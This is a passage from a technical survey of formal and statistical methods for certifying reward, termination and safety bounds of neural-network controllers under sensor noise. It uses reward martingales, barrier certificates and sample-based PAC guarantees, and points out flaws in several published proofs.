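Suppose the cart stands outside its goal set, its policy never commands any movement, and every step earns 0. Let h be −100 outside the goal set and 0 inside. Outside the goal set, the pre-expectation is 0 − 100 = −100, which equals h, so h qualifies as an upper reward martingale. This would imply that the expected reward is at most −100, but the actual reward is 0. The bound fails because the cart never reaches the goal set, so the value of h outside has no connection to its value inside.

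The bounds can also fail for a system that stops with probability 1. Suppose the unbiased walk from the previous section, which starts at 1 and stops at 0, earns 1 for each step down and −1 for each step up. Its total reward when it stops is 1. But each step earns 0 on average, so h = 0 is both an upper and a lower reward martingale, and the theorem would put the expected reward at 0. Y changes by only 1 per step, so the only violated condition is that the expected stopping time must be finite.

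*Expected-Cost Analysis for Probabilistic Programs and Semantics-Level Adaption of Optional Stopping Theorems* (Wang, Hoffmann and Reps, 2021) uses an equivalent walk to explain what goes wrong. The inequality holds at T exactly when the probability of still running at step n, multiplied by the expected gap between Y's value then and its value on arrival, shrinks to zero as n grows. In the unbiased walk, about 8% of runs are still going after 100 steps, and their average total so far is about −11.6, which balances the 92% that have already stopped with a total of 1. The remaining runs fall further behind as their number shrinks, so the product stays at 1.

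The 2019 work on programs shows that if every step has a cost of zero or more and h is never negative, h is an upper bound on the total cost, even without assuming termination. The assumption is still needed when rewards have mixed signs. The result covers the cart's bound of −26.7, since a reward of −1 is a cost of 1, and the bound itself then shows that the expected time is finite.

A fixed time limit on every episode, which many simulators have, also meets the theorem's requirements. But an episode can then end outside the goal set, where h may fall outside the range from K to K′. The designer must either add the remaining time to the state or use the lowest and highest values of h over all states, which usually gives much looser bounds.

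### Unusually high or low rewards

A good average can hide occasional disasters. For a reward c above the upper bound on the expected reward, Zhi and colleagues give the tail bound

P(R ≥ c) ≤ α + β·exp(−γc²),

and they bound P(R ≤ c) in the same form when c lies below the lower bound.

The proof divides episodes at some step n*. The probability of a longer episode is at most α = a·exp(−b·n*), where a and b describe how quickly P(T > n) falls. The system therefore needs a termination time T whose tail probability P(T > n) falls exponentially, not only one with a finite average. A ranking supermartingale with bounded changes per step can prove this exponential fall. For shorter episodes, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that Y has moved far from its starting value.

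Since α does not depend on c, the bound levels off at α for extreme rewards. With α = 0.01, even a total reward of minus one million has a bound of at least 1%. A larger n* reduces α, but it should also weaken the exponential term, because Y has more steps in which to move. Over n* steps, Hoeffding's inequality gives

exp(−2λ²/(n*·w²)),

where λ is the distance from c to the bound on the expected reward, and w is the width of the range of possible one-step changes in Y. The published proof replaces the value of Y on arrival with its value after one step, which drops n* from this formula. The resulting constants are too optimistic.

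A system that stops with probability 1/2 at each step and earns −1 per step shows the difference. Its expected reward is −2, and the function that is −2 before stopping and 0 afterwards is an exact reward martingale. A reward of −12 or less requires at least 12 steps, which has a probability of 1 in 2,048. The exponential term in the published proof is about 4 in a million, and a large n* makes α negligible, so the claimed bound is lower than the true probability and therefore false. With n* restored, the best choice is n* = 4, which gives a valid but loose bound of about 11%. If n* grows in proportion to the distance λ, both terms of the corrected bound shrink exponentially, so it no longer levels off.

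Research on probabilistic programs offers tighter bounds. *Concentration-Bound Analysis for Probabilistic Programs and Probabilistic Recurrence Relations* (2020) bounds the average of an exponential function of the total cost. This method uses the whole distribution of each step instead of only its range, and for the system above it gives a bound of about 0.8% on the same event.

Another option is to bound the expected value of the squared cost or of higher powers. In an example from *Central Moment Analysis for Cost Accumulators in Probabilistic Programs* (2020), a program with input d has an expected cost of at most 2d + 4 and an expected squared cost of at most 4d² + 22d + 28. For d = 10, Markov's inequality limits the probability of a cost of 240 or more to 10% using the expected cost and to 1.1% using the expected squared cost. These probability bounds also approach zero as the cost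 threshold grows. According to *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024), such bounds on running time fall more slowly than exponential ones but do not require bounded changes per step.

### The cost of checking on a grid

To find h, Zhi and colleagues use the same loop of training and checking as for termination certificates, with the same kind of slack to cover the states between grid points. For an upper reward martingale, every grid point s̃ outside the goal set must satisfy

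E[h(f(s̃, π(s̃ + δ)))] ≤ h(s̃) − r_max − κ, with κ = τ·L_h·(1 + L_f·(1 + L_π)).

Here r_max is the highest possible reward for one step, τ is the grid spacing, and L_h, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of h, the dynamics and the policy. For a lower reward martingale, the average must be at least h(s̃) − r_min + κ, where r_min is the lowest possible reward.

With a spacing of 0.02 and Lipschitz constants of 10 for h, 1 for the dynamics and 5 for the policy, the slack is

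κ = 0.02 × 10 × (1 + 1 × 6) = 1.4

reward units per step. If each step earns −1, the lower reward martingale must rise by 2.4 per step instead of 1. The upper one must fall by 0.4, although without the slack it could rise by 1. Over an episode of 100 steps, this can move each bound about 140 units away from the true expected reward. Reducing the slack to 0.05 would take a grid 28 times as fine, with 784 times as many points for two state variables and over 600,000 times as many for four.

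A steeper h does not help a lower reward martingale pass, because the slack κ also grows with L_h. In one step, h can rise by at most L_h times the distance the state moves. With the numbers above, κ is 0.14·L_h, so no h can pass if each step moves the state by less than 0.14. A system that moves more slowly than this needs a finer grid.

MountainCar, one of the test tasks, is such a system. In its standard version, each step earns −1, and the position and speed of a car at rest change by a total of at most 0.007 in the next step. The reported spacing is 0.01, so even if the policy's Lipschitz constant were zero, κ would be at least 0.02·L_h, while h could rise by at most 0.007·L_h. No lower reward martingale can therefore pass the published condition in these units. The reported lower bounds for MountainCar require either rescaled state variables or a more precise check than the published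 one.

The formula has another problem in MountainCar and CartPole, where the policy picks from a list of actions and so has no Lipschitz constant. The noise could provide a substitute. If the observation has a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.1, moving the true state by 0.02 changes the probability of any set of actions by at most 8 percentage points. The average of h over the next states then changes gradually, even though the policy's choice of action changes abruptly. A proof for these tasks would need a condition of this kind.

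### Tests on four small systems

Zhi and colleagues tested four systems. CartPole has four state variables, while MountainCar and B1 and B2, two benchmarks from research on reachability analysis, have two each. The policies had two or three layers of 100 to 300 neurons. Each observed variable had an independent error drawn from a uniform or normal distribution.

For each system, some policies were trained on exact states and others on a state space divided into boxes, with one fixed action per box. The boxes simplify the check because the program can compute the average value of h exactly at a grid point. It multiplies the probability that a noisy observation falls into each box by the value of h after that box's action, then adds up the results. For policies trained on exact states, the program must instead bound the average by dividing the noise into cells.

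The table shows the total time, in seconds, to train and check one function. The paper gives no unit, but a run listed as 3,484 finished within the 60-minute limit, which is 3,600 seconds.

| System and noise | Upper, ordinary policy | Upper, boxes | Lower, ordinary policy | Lower, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, normal (σ = 0.1) | 2,076 | 1,663 | 2,302 | 1,987 |
| CartPole, uniform (±0.2) | 1,427 | 1,310 | 1,658 | 1,616 |
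| B1, normal (σ = 0.3) | 623 | 546 | 1,036 | 670 |
| B1, uniform (±0.5) | 647 | 577 | 1,225 | 856 |

Computing both bounds for CartPole with normal noise and an ordinary policy took about 73 minutes in total. A separate comparison of settings lists 1,427 seconds for B1 with normal noise instead of 623. The 1,427 figure is probably a copying error, because it matches the CartPole result with uniform noise.

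Starting with a coarser grid did not save time. With an initial spacing of 0.04, the search timed out on CartPole, B1 and B2, while 0.02 worked for all three. For MountainCar, increasing the initial spacing from 0.01 to 0.014 nearly tripled the time because the program had to refine the grid and train again.

Zhi and colleagues tested the bounds by simulating 200 episodes from each of a range of starting states. The certified bounds enclosed the average simulated rewards, mostly with small gaps. The gaps are small partly because the training penalizes an upper bound more than 0.1 above the best simulated reward and a lower bound more than 0.1 below the worst. Without this penalty, the bounds were clearly looser. Whether a bound is valid depends only on the check, not on the simulations.

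The gap between the bounds showed no clear trend as the noise in MountainCar increased, and Zhi and colleagues could not say what determines its size. The computed tail bounds stayed above the simulated frequencies, but because of the missing n*, this agreement supports the tail bounds only for the systems and rewards tested.

### Assumptions behind the reward bounds

Before computing any reward bounds, Zhi and colleagues used the method of Lechner and colleagues to check that their test systems are finitely terminating. This requirement suits tasks that end at a goal better than it suits balancing tasks. In standard CartPole, an episode ends early only if the pole leans too far or the cart moves too far from the centre, so without a time limit an episode under a perfect policy would never end.

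The dynamics and the policy must be deterministic, so the observation error is the only source of randomness. Wind or a slipping wheel would add a random term to the dynamics, and the pre-expectation would have to average over that term too.

The definition of the pre-expectation also uses the wrong reward. Its r is the reward for the action that the policy would take with an exact observation, but the system earns the reward for the perturbed action. The grid check avoids this error because r_max and r_min cover every possible reward, but using these extremes loosens the bounds when rewards vary. Suppose the cart's reward at each step is minus its current distance from the mark, instead of −1. Its expected total reward from 1 m is about −1.9. The extreme rewards outside the goal set are −1 and −0.1, and the expected time is about 4 steps, so even an infinitely fine grid could only place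 the expected reward between about −4 and −0.4. Bounding the reward separately near each grid point would remove most of this looseness.

Normally distributed errors cause a different difficulty because they can produce observations outside the bounded state space that the method requires. Standard CartPole ends an episode when the pole leans by more than about 0.21 radians. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, about 4% of readings from an upright pole exceed that limit. An ordinary network still returns an action for such a reading, but a policy defined on boxes needs an explicit rule, such as using the nearest box. Without one, the action probabilities in the check will not add up to 1.

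The errors must also be independent over time, as in the termination proof. If the cart's sensor has a single uniformly drawn error that never changes, the expected reward is minus infinity, even though the certificate for the bound of −26.7 still passes the check.

### Simulation as an alternative

If the noise distribution and the dynamics are known, a designer can also estimate the expected reward by simulation. For one starting state, this takes far less computation than finding a reward martingale, and it works for large networks and many state variables. But the result holds only with a stated level of confidence, and rare long episodes can distort it. A reward martingale covers all starting states at once and has no sampling error.

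*Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) develops the statistical approach. It trains a policy for 300,000 steps, records 100 further episodes and uses them to compute a PAC-Bayes bound on the discounted reward, with an error tolerance of 2.5%. Such a bound holds with a chosen probability over the recorded data. Another 100 episodes test how well the bound predicts the reward. The method needs no grid or model of the dynamics, but its guarantee applies only to conditions like those in the recorded episodes.

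Recent work on supermartingales has mostly addressed other properties. For example, the value-function certificates of Abate and colleagues do not bound the reward. Abate and colleagues suggest that learning value functions from data could extend such certificates to large or continuous state spaces. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains certificates for reaching a goal while avoiding danger, and builds the bounds used to check them into the training. This method handles larger systems than earlier ones, but its practical limit is about five state variables, only one more than CartPole has.

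## Bounding the probability of entering an unsafe state

When a crash is unacceptable, the designer needs a bound on the probability that the system ever enters an unsafe state, and a bound on the reward is not enough. A barrier certificate can provide this bound. It is a function B of the true state that is low where the system starts and high in the unsafe set, with a condition that keeps B from increasing as the system runs. UniQQ, a 2024 tool by Zhi and colleagues, uses barrier certificates for both certain and probabilistic safety.

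### Safety under every possible error

For certain safety, B must meet three conditions for some number q that is at least 0 and below 1:

- B(s) ≤ 0 in every starting state
- B(s) > 0 in every unsafe state
- B(f(s, π(s + δ))) ≤ q·B(s) for every state s and every δ in the support of the noise

If B is zero or negative now, the last condition keeps it zero or negative at the next step. B therefore never becomes positive, and the system never enters the unsafe set.

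Suppose the cart starts 0.5 m from the mark, never stops, and is unsafe at 1 m or more. For errors of at most 0.2 m, B(s) = |s| − 0.5 is a certificate. Each step gives |s'| ≤ 0.5|s| + 0.1, so B(s') ≤ 0.5·B(s) − 0.15. The condition holds for q = 0.5 with a margin of 0.15, which is large enough for about 14 grid points to cover the 2 m of track between the limits.

These conditions do not involve probabilities, so the proof also covers dependent errors and an adversary limited to errors in the support. But it cannot show that the cart is safe under normally distributed noise, because the support then includes errors large enough to move the cart anywhere.

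UniQQ can also search for a two-step certificate. B must be zero or negative at the start and after the first step, and two such states in a row must lead to a third. This is easier to satisfy because a state where B is zero or negative may lead to one where B is positive, as long as the system cannot reach the first state in one step from another state where B is zero or negative.

### A barrier that holds on average

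The probabilistic version requires B to be at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 in the unsafe set. In every other state, the average of B after the next step must not exceed its current value. B is then a supermartingale until the system enters the unsafe set.

Ville's inequality limits how often such a quantity can climb. A gambler who starts with 1 euro and never has a bet in their favour has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 euros. If the chance were higher, the gambler could quit on reaching 20 euros and make a profit on average. In the same way, the probability that B ever reaches 1 is at most B(s₀), so

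P(safe for ever) ≥ 1 − B(s₀).

This bound is useful only if the system has a safe region that the noise cannot push it out of. In the state where B is lowest, the average value of B after the next step can stay that low only if every possible next state has the same value. The system must therefore stay among these lowest-value states once it reaches one. The cart under normal noise has no such region, so it eventually leaves its limits.

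With independent uniform errors of up to r, the cart's probability of staying safe forever jumps from 1 to 0 as r passes 1 m. Just above 1 m, a long enough run of extreme errors takes the cart past the limit, and such a run eventually happens. The probability can lie strictly between 0 and 1 only if the system can reach a state where it stays safe permanently, for example by stopping at its goal.

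### A limited number of steps

For a horizon of T steps, B may rise a little on average. If its average rise is at most c in every state, and B is at least λ in the unsafe set, then

P(safe for T steps) ≥ 1 − (B(s₀) + cT)/λ.

Suppose the cart's sensor has independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Its next position is then normally distributed around 0.5s with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. For B(s) = s², the average value of B after one step is 0.25s² + 0.01, so B rises by at most 0.01 on average. From s = 0.5, the probability of staying safe for 50 steps is therefore at least 1 − (0.25 + 0.5) = 0.25. For B(s) = s⁴, the average after one step is 0.0625s⁴ + 0.015s² + 0.0003, and the largest average rise is only 0.00036.

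| B(s) | B(0.5) | Largest average rise | Proven limit on the chance of leaving in 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| s² | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| s⁴ | 0.0625 | 0.00036 | 0.08 |
| exp(30(s² − 1)) | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The true probability of entering an unsafe state is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, and nearly all of it comes from the first step. All three certificates are valid, but the steeper ones give tighter bounds because they assign less risk to positions well inside the limits.

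A steep certificate is harder to check on a grid. With the slack formula from the termination proofs, a grid spacing of τ adds 10τ per step to the rise of s⁴ (capped at 1). Keeping the total increase over 50 steps to one percentage point requires about 50,000 grid points. For the exponential function, adding no more than 10⁻¹⁰ to the limit would require about 75 trillion. A grid check is therefore unlikely to prove a very small failure probability for a real controller with a neural-network certificate, even when the true probability is that small.

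These limits also assume that the errors are independent from step to step. If a single error is drawn from a normal distribution and then held constant, the cart's chance of leaving is 6 × 10⁻⁷, more than 3,000 times the limit proved by the exponential certificate.

### Upper bounds on safety

A lower bound of 0.25 on the probability of safety may mean that the controller is dangerous or that the certificate is loose. An upper bound on the same probability helps distinguish these two cases.

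Let B lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that every state outside the unsafe set satisfies

B(s) ≤ γ·E[B(f(s, π(s + δ)))]

for some γ below 1. If N is the step at which the system enters the unsafe set, the quantity γⁿB(sₙ) never falls on average before step N. Its starting value B(s₀) is therefore at most the average of γ^N·B(s_N). Runs that never enter the unsafe set contribute nothing to this average, because γⁿ shrinks to zero, and every other run contributes at most 1. It follows that the system enters the unsafe set with probability at least B(s₀), so

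P(safe for ever) ≤ 1 − B(s₀).

The factor γ is essential. Without it, B = 1 everywhere would meet the condition and "prove" that every system fails.

For the cart under normal noise, let B be 1 outside the limits and a constant b within them. At every step, the cart has a probability of at least p of leaving the limits, where p is tiny but positive. The condition then holds for b = γp/(1 − γ + γp), which approaches 1 as γ approaches 1. This confirms the earlier result that the cart eventually leaves its limits, however small p is.

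Zhi and colleagues' version of this theorem also requires B to be lower everywhere in the unsafe set than in any starting state. No function can meet this requirement along with the others, because the argument above shows that B(s₀) is at most the average value of B on entry to the unsafe set. The theorem holds without the extra requirement.

Some of their other probability results also need correction. To cover the gaps in the grid, their check for unlimited-time safety requires B to fall by a fixed amount at every grid point outside the unsafe set. This is impossible at the point where B is lowest, since no state has a value that far below it. Their exponential lower bound for a finite horizon can be false. Consider a system that fails with probability 0.1 at each step, with B = 0 before failure and 1 afterwards. For some constants the theorem allows, the bound gives at least an 80% chance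 of safety over any horizon, but the true chance after ten steps is 35%.

A sound exponential bound does exist. If the average of B after the next step is at most B(s) + β(1 − B(s)) in every safe state, the average of 1 − B over runs that are still safe shrinks by at most a factor of 1 − β per step. This gives

P(safe for T steps) ≥ (1 − B(s₀))(1 − β)^T,

which is exact for the system that fails 10% of the time. The linear bound in the previous subsection and the theorem for certain safety are correct as published.

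### What UniQQ found

Zhi and colleagues tested four systems: CartPole, a pendulum, B1, and Tora (a cart on a spring with a rotating arm inside). The policies had two or three layers of 100 or 200 neurons. Each observed variable had an independent error drawn uniformly from [−r, r]. The table shows the cases where UniQQ proved that the system was certain to stay safe, and gives the number of unsafe simulated runs for the other cases.

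| System | State variables | Certain safety proved | No proof found (unsafe runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | r = 0 and 0.01 | r = 0.03 (207) |
| Pendulum | 3 | r = 0 | r = 0.01 (675) and 0.03 (720) |
| Tora | 4 | r = 0 and 0.02 | r = 0.04 (1,113) |
| B1 | 2 | r = 0 and 0.1 | r = 0.2 (43) |

The proofs for CartPole at 0.01 and Tora at 0.02 needed two-step certificates. The paper's grid check for these certificates also requires B to fall at its lowest point, which is impossible, so those two results must rest on a different check. Searching for a two-step certificate that proves safety with certainty took 33% to 45% less time than searching for an ordinary one (1,059 seconds instead of 1,755 for CartPole).

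The number of simulated runs is unclear. If there was one run from each of 10,000 starting states, the 207 failures are about 2% of runs. But the text describes 10,000 runs from each state, which would make the failure rate about two in a million. Either way, a single unsafe run rules out certain safety, so the failures show that there was no proof of safety for the tool to find at the larger radii.

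At these larger radii, UniQQ's lower bounds for unlimited time fell towards zero as the noise grew. The simulated frequencies lay within these bounds and those for a fixed number of steps. Given the problems with the theorems, this agreement is evidence that the trained functions describe the systems well, but it does not prove every bound.

As with the reward bounds, part of the agreement comes from a training penalty, which improved the unlimited-time lower bounds by 47.5% on average and the upper bounds by 31.7%. The published probabilities are averages over 10,000 starting states. The guarantee for a single starting state s₀ is 1 − B(s₀), which can be much lower than the average.

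### Reaching a goal without entering danger

A robot that never moves may be perfectly safe. The reach-avoid supermartingales of Žikelić and colleagues also require progress, by combining a barrier with the ranking supermartingale used to prove termination. To show that the system reaches its target without entering the unsafe set with probability at least p, a continuous function V must satisfy four conditions:

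- V(s) ≥ 0 in every state
- V(s) ≤ 1 in every starting state
- V(s) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state
- outside the target, wherever V(s) ≤ 1/(1 − p), V falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 on average at the next step

By Ville's inequality, the probability that V ever rises from 1 to 1/(1 − p) is at most 1 − p. In all other runs, V stays below that level, where it keeps falling on average. Since V cannot be negative, these runs must reach the target.

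For the cart under normal noise, the target is all positions within 0.2 m of the mark. The function V(s) = 16s⁴ is 1 at the starting position of 0.5 m and 16 at the limit of 1 m. Outside the target, V falls by an average of at least 0.0096 per step. The cart therefore eventually reaches the target without passing the limit with probability at least 15/16, or about 94%.

V does not have to decrease inside the target, so a grid check can succeed here. For the cart, the check takes about 13,000 points. The drawback is that the guarantee ends when the system reaches the target.

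The method excludes p = 1 when there is an unsafe set, because 1/(1 − p) would be infinite. Žikelić and colleagues model the noise as part of the dynamics, but V only has to fall on average over the possible next states, so the argument also covers random observation errors. They find V with the usual loop of training and checking, and the same loop can also train a policy from scratch.

### Building a finite model

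In 2020, Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the search for a certificate with probabilistic model checking, which computes exact probabilities for systems with finitely many states. Their algorithm, MOSAIC, constructs such a system from a neural-network policy:

1. It divides the starting states into boxes.
2. It bounds the network's output on each box and keeps splitting the box until the policy picks a single action throughout each piece.
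3. For each piece and each possible fault, it computes a box that contains every next state.
4. It repeats this from the new boxes until it reaches the time limit or a box that contains a failure state.
5. A model checker computes the highest probability of failure, assuming that an adversary picks the piece at each step and chance decides the fault.

MOSAIC calculates an upper bound on the probability of failure for every state in a starting box. If the bound is too high, MOSAIC splits the box and repeats the calculation.

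The tests used a pendulum and CartPole, with policies of three layers of 64 neurons. The fault affected actions by making the system carry out a command twice with probability 0.2. Over seven steps, a single starting state has at most 2⁷ = 128 possible histories, few enough for a computer to list. The boxes are needed because there are infinitely many starting states.

The longest horizon that Bacci and Parker reported was also seven steps. The pendulum model had about 160,000 states, rising to 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting, and took roughly 50 minutes. CartPole needed up to 75,000 states and 30 minutes. The bound on the probability of failure was zero for part of the pendulum's starting region.

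Unlike the grid checks, this method needs no Lipschitz constants, so it suits policies that pick from a list of actions. But it requires each step to have finitely many random outcomes, so the designer would first have to divide continuous sensor noise into cells. The short horizon is a more serious limitation, since a CartPole episode can last hundreds of steps.

### Certificates that change with time

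A single function B has to work for any number of remaining steps. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) instead uses a separate function R(s, i) for each number of remaining steps i. R(s, i) is a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal safely from state s within i steps.

The exact probabilities follow from a backward calculation. They are 1 in the goal, 0 in the unsafe set and 0 everywhere else when no steps remain. In all other cases, the probability with i steps left is the average, over the next state, of the probability with i − 1 steps left. R has to stay below these values, except for small permitted excesses. A continuous polynomial cannot easily be zero throughout the unsafe set, so R may exceed the values there by α, and it may break the averaging rule by βᵢ at step i. With the same α at every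 step, the guarantee for a horizon of H steps is

P(reach the goal safely) ≥ R(s₀, H) − α − (β₁ + … + β_H).

Mazouz and colleagues find all these functions in a single convex optimization problem, so any local optimum is also a global one. The method requires the functions, dynamics and controllers to be polynomial, so it does not apply directly to neural-network policies. In the worst case, it takes (H + 1)³ times as much computation as finding one function for all times, or about 130,000 times as much for 50 steps.

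However, separate functions can be simpler. With four state variables, a polynomial of degree 4 has 70 terms and one of degree 8 has 495. Computation grows with the cube of the total number of terms, so one function of degree 8 takes about as much computation as seven of degree 4, which are enough for six steps. Mazouz and colleagues argue that several low-degree functions often give a better bound than one high-degree function.

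They also propose a version that needs less computation because it uses one function for all times, but its conditions don't require progress toward the goal. A cart that never moves satisfies them with R = 1 at its starting position and R = 0 in the unsafe set, which would imply that the cart is certain to reach its goal. Žikelić and colleagues' conditions rule out this case because they require the function to fall by a fixed amount on average.

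### Continuous time

The system in *Training with Hard Constraints* changes continuously and receives random pushes at every instant. In one dimension, its position follows

ds = f(s, π(s)) dt + g(s) dw,

where f is now the average rate of change, g is the strength of the noise and w is Brownian motion, the continuous counterpart of a random walk. The average over the next state becomes an average rate of change of V:

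f(s, π(s))·V′(s) + ½g(s)²·V″(s).

If V is never negative, is at most 1 at the start, and is at least β in the unsafe set, and if this rate is negative everywhere outside the goal and the unsafe set, then the system reaches its goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/β. Setting β to 20 makes this bound 95%.

For a continuous-time version of the cart with ds = −s dt + 0.2 dw, the function V(s) = 16s⁴ has an average rate of change of −64s⁴ + 3.84s². This is negative when |s| is above 0.245, so with probability at least 15/16, the cart gets within 0.25 m of the mark before it leaves its limits.

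The formula needs only the derivatives of V at the present state, so the program does not have to divide the noise into cells. It still has to divide the state space, which is why it is limited to about five variables. For larger systems, the paper replaces the complete check with a check of randomly sampled states. It fixes all but the last layer of the certificate network, so finding the last layer's weights becomes a linear program, which can handle a very large number of samples. This version works for at least ten variables.

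The sampled version gives a weaker guarantee. With high confidence, the conditions hold everywhere except in a region that has low probability under the sampling distribution. But the controller may steer the system into that region, so a small chance of sampling a violation does not by itself imply a small chance of failure. Both versions also assume that the policy observes the true state, so neither covers sensor errors. The Brownian motion represents disturbances to the system, such as wind.

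## Checking the noise assumption for a deployed controller

The guarantees so far take the perturbation budget or the noise distribution as given, except for smoothing, where the designer adds the noise and knows its distribution. For a real sensor, the budget or distribution has to come from a data sheet, physical limits or measurements. Measuring a sensor's error requires a more accurate reference, such as a motion-capture system that tracks a robot from outside.

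### Estimating a budget or a distribution

The simplest way to choose a per-step budget ε is to record N errors and take the largest. If all errors are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, the chance that the next n errors stay within this limit is N/(N + n), because the largest of all N + n errors is equally likely to be any one of them. With 1,000 recorded errors and an episode of 1,000 steps, the budget holds for the whole episode only half the time. Raising this to 99% takes 99,000 recorded errors. A designer can add a safety margin instead, but cannot justify its size from the data alone.

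Estimating a distribution has a similar weakness. Suppose 1,000 readings from the cart's sensor fit a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. They determine the standard deviation to within a few per cent but give little information about rare faults. If one reading in 10,000 were wrong by 3 m, there would be a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 readings contained the fault. A single such fault moves the cart about 1.5 m from the mark. At one step per second, the cart should stay within 1 m of the mark for billions of years under the fitted distribution, but with these faults it would leave that range after less than three hours on average.

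A set of dependent errors can contain much less information than the same number of independent ones. If the sensor draws a new bias each time it is switched on, 10,000 readings from one run contain only one draw of the bias. Errors may also be correlated over time without a constant bias. If the correlation between consecutive errors is 0.9 and fades geometrically as the readings get further apart, 1,900 readings determine the average error about as well as 100 independent ones. The measurements should cover many separate runs, because dependence can determine whether a controller like the cart's ever reaches its goal.

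### The dispute over bounded and random errors

In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) argue that known, fixed bounds on disturbances are uncommon in practice and make controllers too cautious. They instead treat disturbances as random and possibly unbounded. They consider this a natural model for errors from Kalman filters, which combine measurements with a model's predictions.

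*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this excessive caution. The system is a predator-prey model with a normally distributed disturbance, cut off at ±1, with a standard deviation of 0.15. A worst-case method must allow for disturbances of more than six standard deviations, which occur about twice in a billion draws, so it could not certify any starting state. A sample-based method certified 73% of the safe set for one step at a time, with a risk of at most 10% per step.

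Bounds are useful because they need no assumption about how errors arise. An attacker's errors have no fixed distribution to estimate, and the attacker can choose an error because it was rare in the data. Bounds also tolerate unknown correlation between errors and some drift. If a sensor drifts, a bound of 0.2 m remains valid as long as the drift and noise together stay below 0.2 m, while an assumption of independent errors with mean zero fails as soon as the drift begins.

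Mestres and colleagues accept that unbounded noise rules out safety for unlimited time, so they guarantee safety only for H steps. If every step from a safe state is safe with probability at least 1 − p, the whole run is safe with probability at least (1 − p)^H. Their simulations of a four-legged robot used p = 0.1 and H = 20, which gives a guaranteed probability of only 12%, although far more than 12% of runs stayed safe. A 99% guarantee for 20 steps would require p = 0.0005. The same guarantee for an hour at ten steps per second would require p below three in ten million, and few data sets are large enough to support a claim about such rare errors.

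The choice between a random and a worst-case perturbation model therefore depends mainly on whether an attack or a persistent fault is plausible. If either is, a distribution fitted to ordinary noise is the wrong model, however much data supports it. Otherwise, we can use a random model to prove useful claims, at least about short runs, in cases where a worst-case method proves nothing.

### Guarantees learned from samples

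Wu and colleagues derive guarantees without estimating the distribution. They assume that the designer knows the dynamics and has M independent samples of the disturbance. Their guarantees are "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which means that each one allows a small risk of failure and also has a small chance of being false because the samples were unrepresentative.

Their main method searches for a polynomial h that is zero or negative outside the safe set. The certified region consists of the safe states where h is positive. For every safe state s and every sampled disturbance dⱼ, the polynomial must satisfy

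h(f(s, dⱼ)) ≥ γh(s),

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1, and f here includes the controller. None of the sampled disturbances can then move the system out of the certified region.

A new disturbance might still do so. To limit this risk, Wu and colleagues use the scenario approach, a theory of optimization with sampled constraints. If h has m adjustable coefficients, the solution depends on at most m of the samples. All the others passed a test that they did not influence, so they are evidence about new disturbances. With confidence 1 − α, a new disturbance breaks the condition with probability at most p if

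M ≥ (2/p)(ln(1/α) + m).

The condition covers all states at once, so the system stays in the region for k steps with probability at least (1 − p)^k.

In the paper's first example, the safe set is a disc and h is a degree-4 polynomial in two variables, with 15 coefficients. For p = 0.01 and 99.9% confidence, the formula requires 4,382 samples. The certified region covered 65% of the disc, with a guarantee of 95% over five steps, which falls to 37% over 100 steps. A worst-case method needed a degree-8 polynomial and certified only 45% of the disc, but its guarantee has no time limit. Raising the sampled method's 100-step guarantee to 99% would take about 436,000 samples, and the optimization already took over seven minutes with 4,382.

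Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra samples. In the same example, going from 99% to 99.9999% adds only about 1,800, because the formula contains the logarithm of 1/α. *A data-driven approach for safety quantification of non-linear stochastic systems* (Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues, 2024) achieves the same logarithmic growth for noise that is added to the next state. The paper contrasts this with an earlier method whose sample count is proportional to 1/α and would therefore grow 10,000-fold for the same increase in confidence.

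The stated confidence limits the chance of a false certificate only for a single data set. If a designer keeps drawing new data until a certificate is accepted, the overall chance of a false certificate grows with each attempt and can exceed that limit.

The method can still be too strict, because every sample must pass. For a model of a jet engine with uniformly distributed disturbances, it found no certified region even with p as high as 0.99. Wu and colleagues' second method requires a barrier condition to hold only on average over the samples, with a margin for sampling error. It worked for the jet engine, with a bound only about 0.01 lower than with a known distribution. But for the disc example, the formula requires at least 21 million samples, and the guarantee covers a single step from a state chosen in advance.

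Wu and colleagues warn that such a guarantee does not directly extend to the states a system visits over several steps. Mestres and colleagues extend the guarantee for their own sample-based controllers to several steps by adding up the chances of error at each step. Their proof has a gap, because the controller uses the same data throughout and could steer the robot towards states where those data are misleading. Drawing fresh samples at every step would avoid the problem.

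None of these experiments used a neural-network policy. The formulas would allow f to include one, but Wu and colleagues' solver requires polynomials. Their largest system had six state variables.

Mestres and colleagues also tested one of their controllers on a real four-legged robot crossing a slanted, slippery ramp. They recorded disturbances over 5,000 steps and measured the robot's position by motion capture. The robot stayed within its limits in four of five runs, while a controller that ignored the disturbances consistently failed. But disturbances at successive steps on a ramp are unlikely to be independent, and one failure in five runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to 66% at 95% confidence.

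### Testing a policy as a black box

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical acceptance test for buyers who can run a policy but not inspect it. The test runs 10,000 independent episodes for each noise setting and computes an upper bound on the failure probability. An episode fails if the policy does not complete its task or if its total safety cost exceeds a set limit.

The bound is the exact binomial bound Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If k of N episodes fail, the bound p is the failure probability at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability α. With no failures, (1 − p)^N = α, so p is approximately ln(1/α)/N. At 95% confidence (α = 0.05), this is about 3/N. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. For InnoCube's seven successful manoeuvres, the exact bound is 35%.

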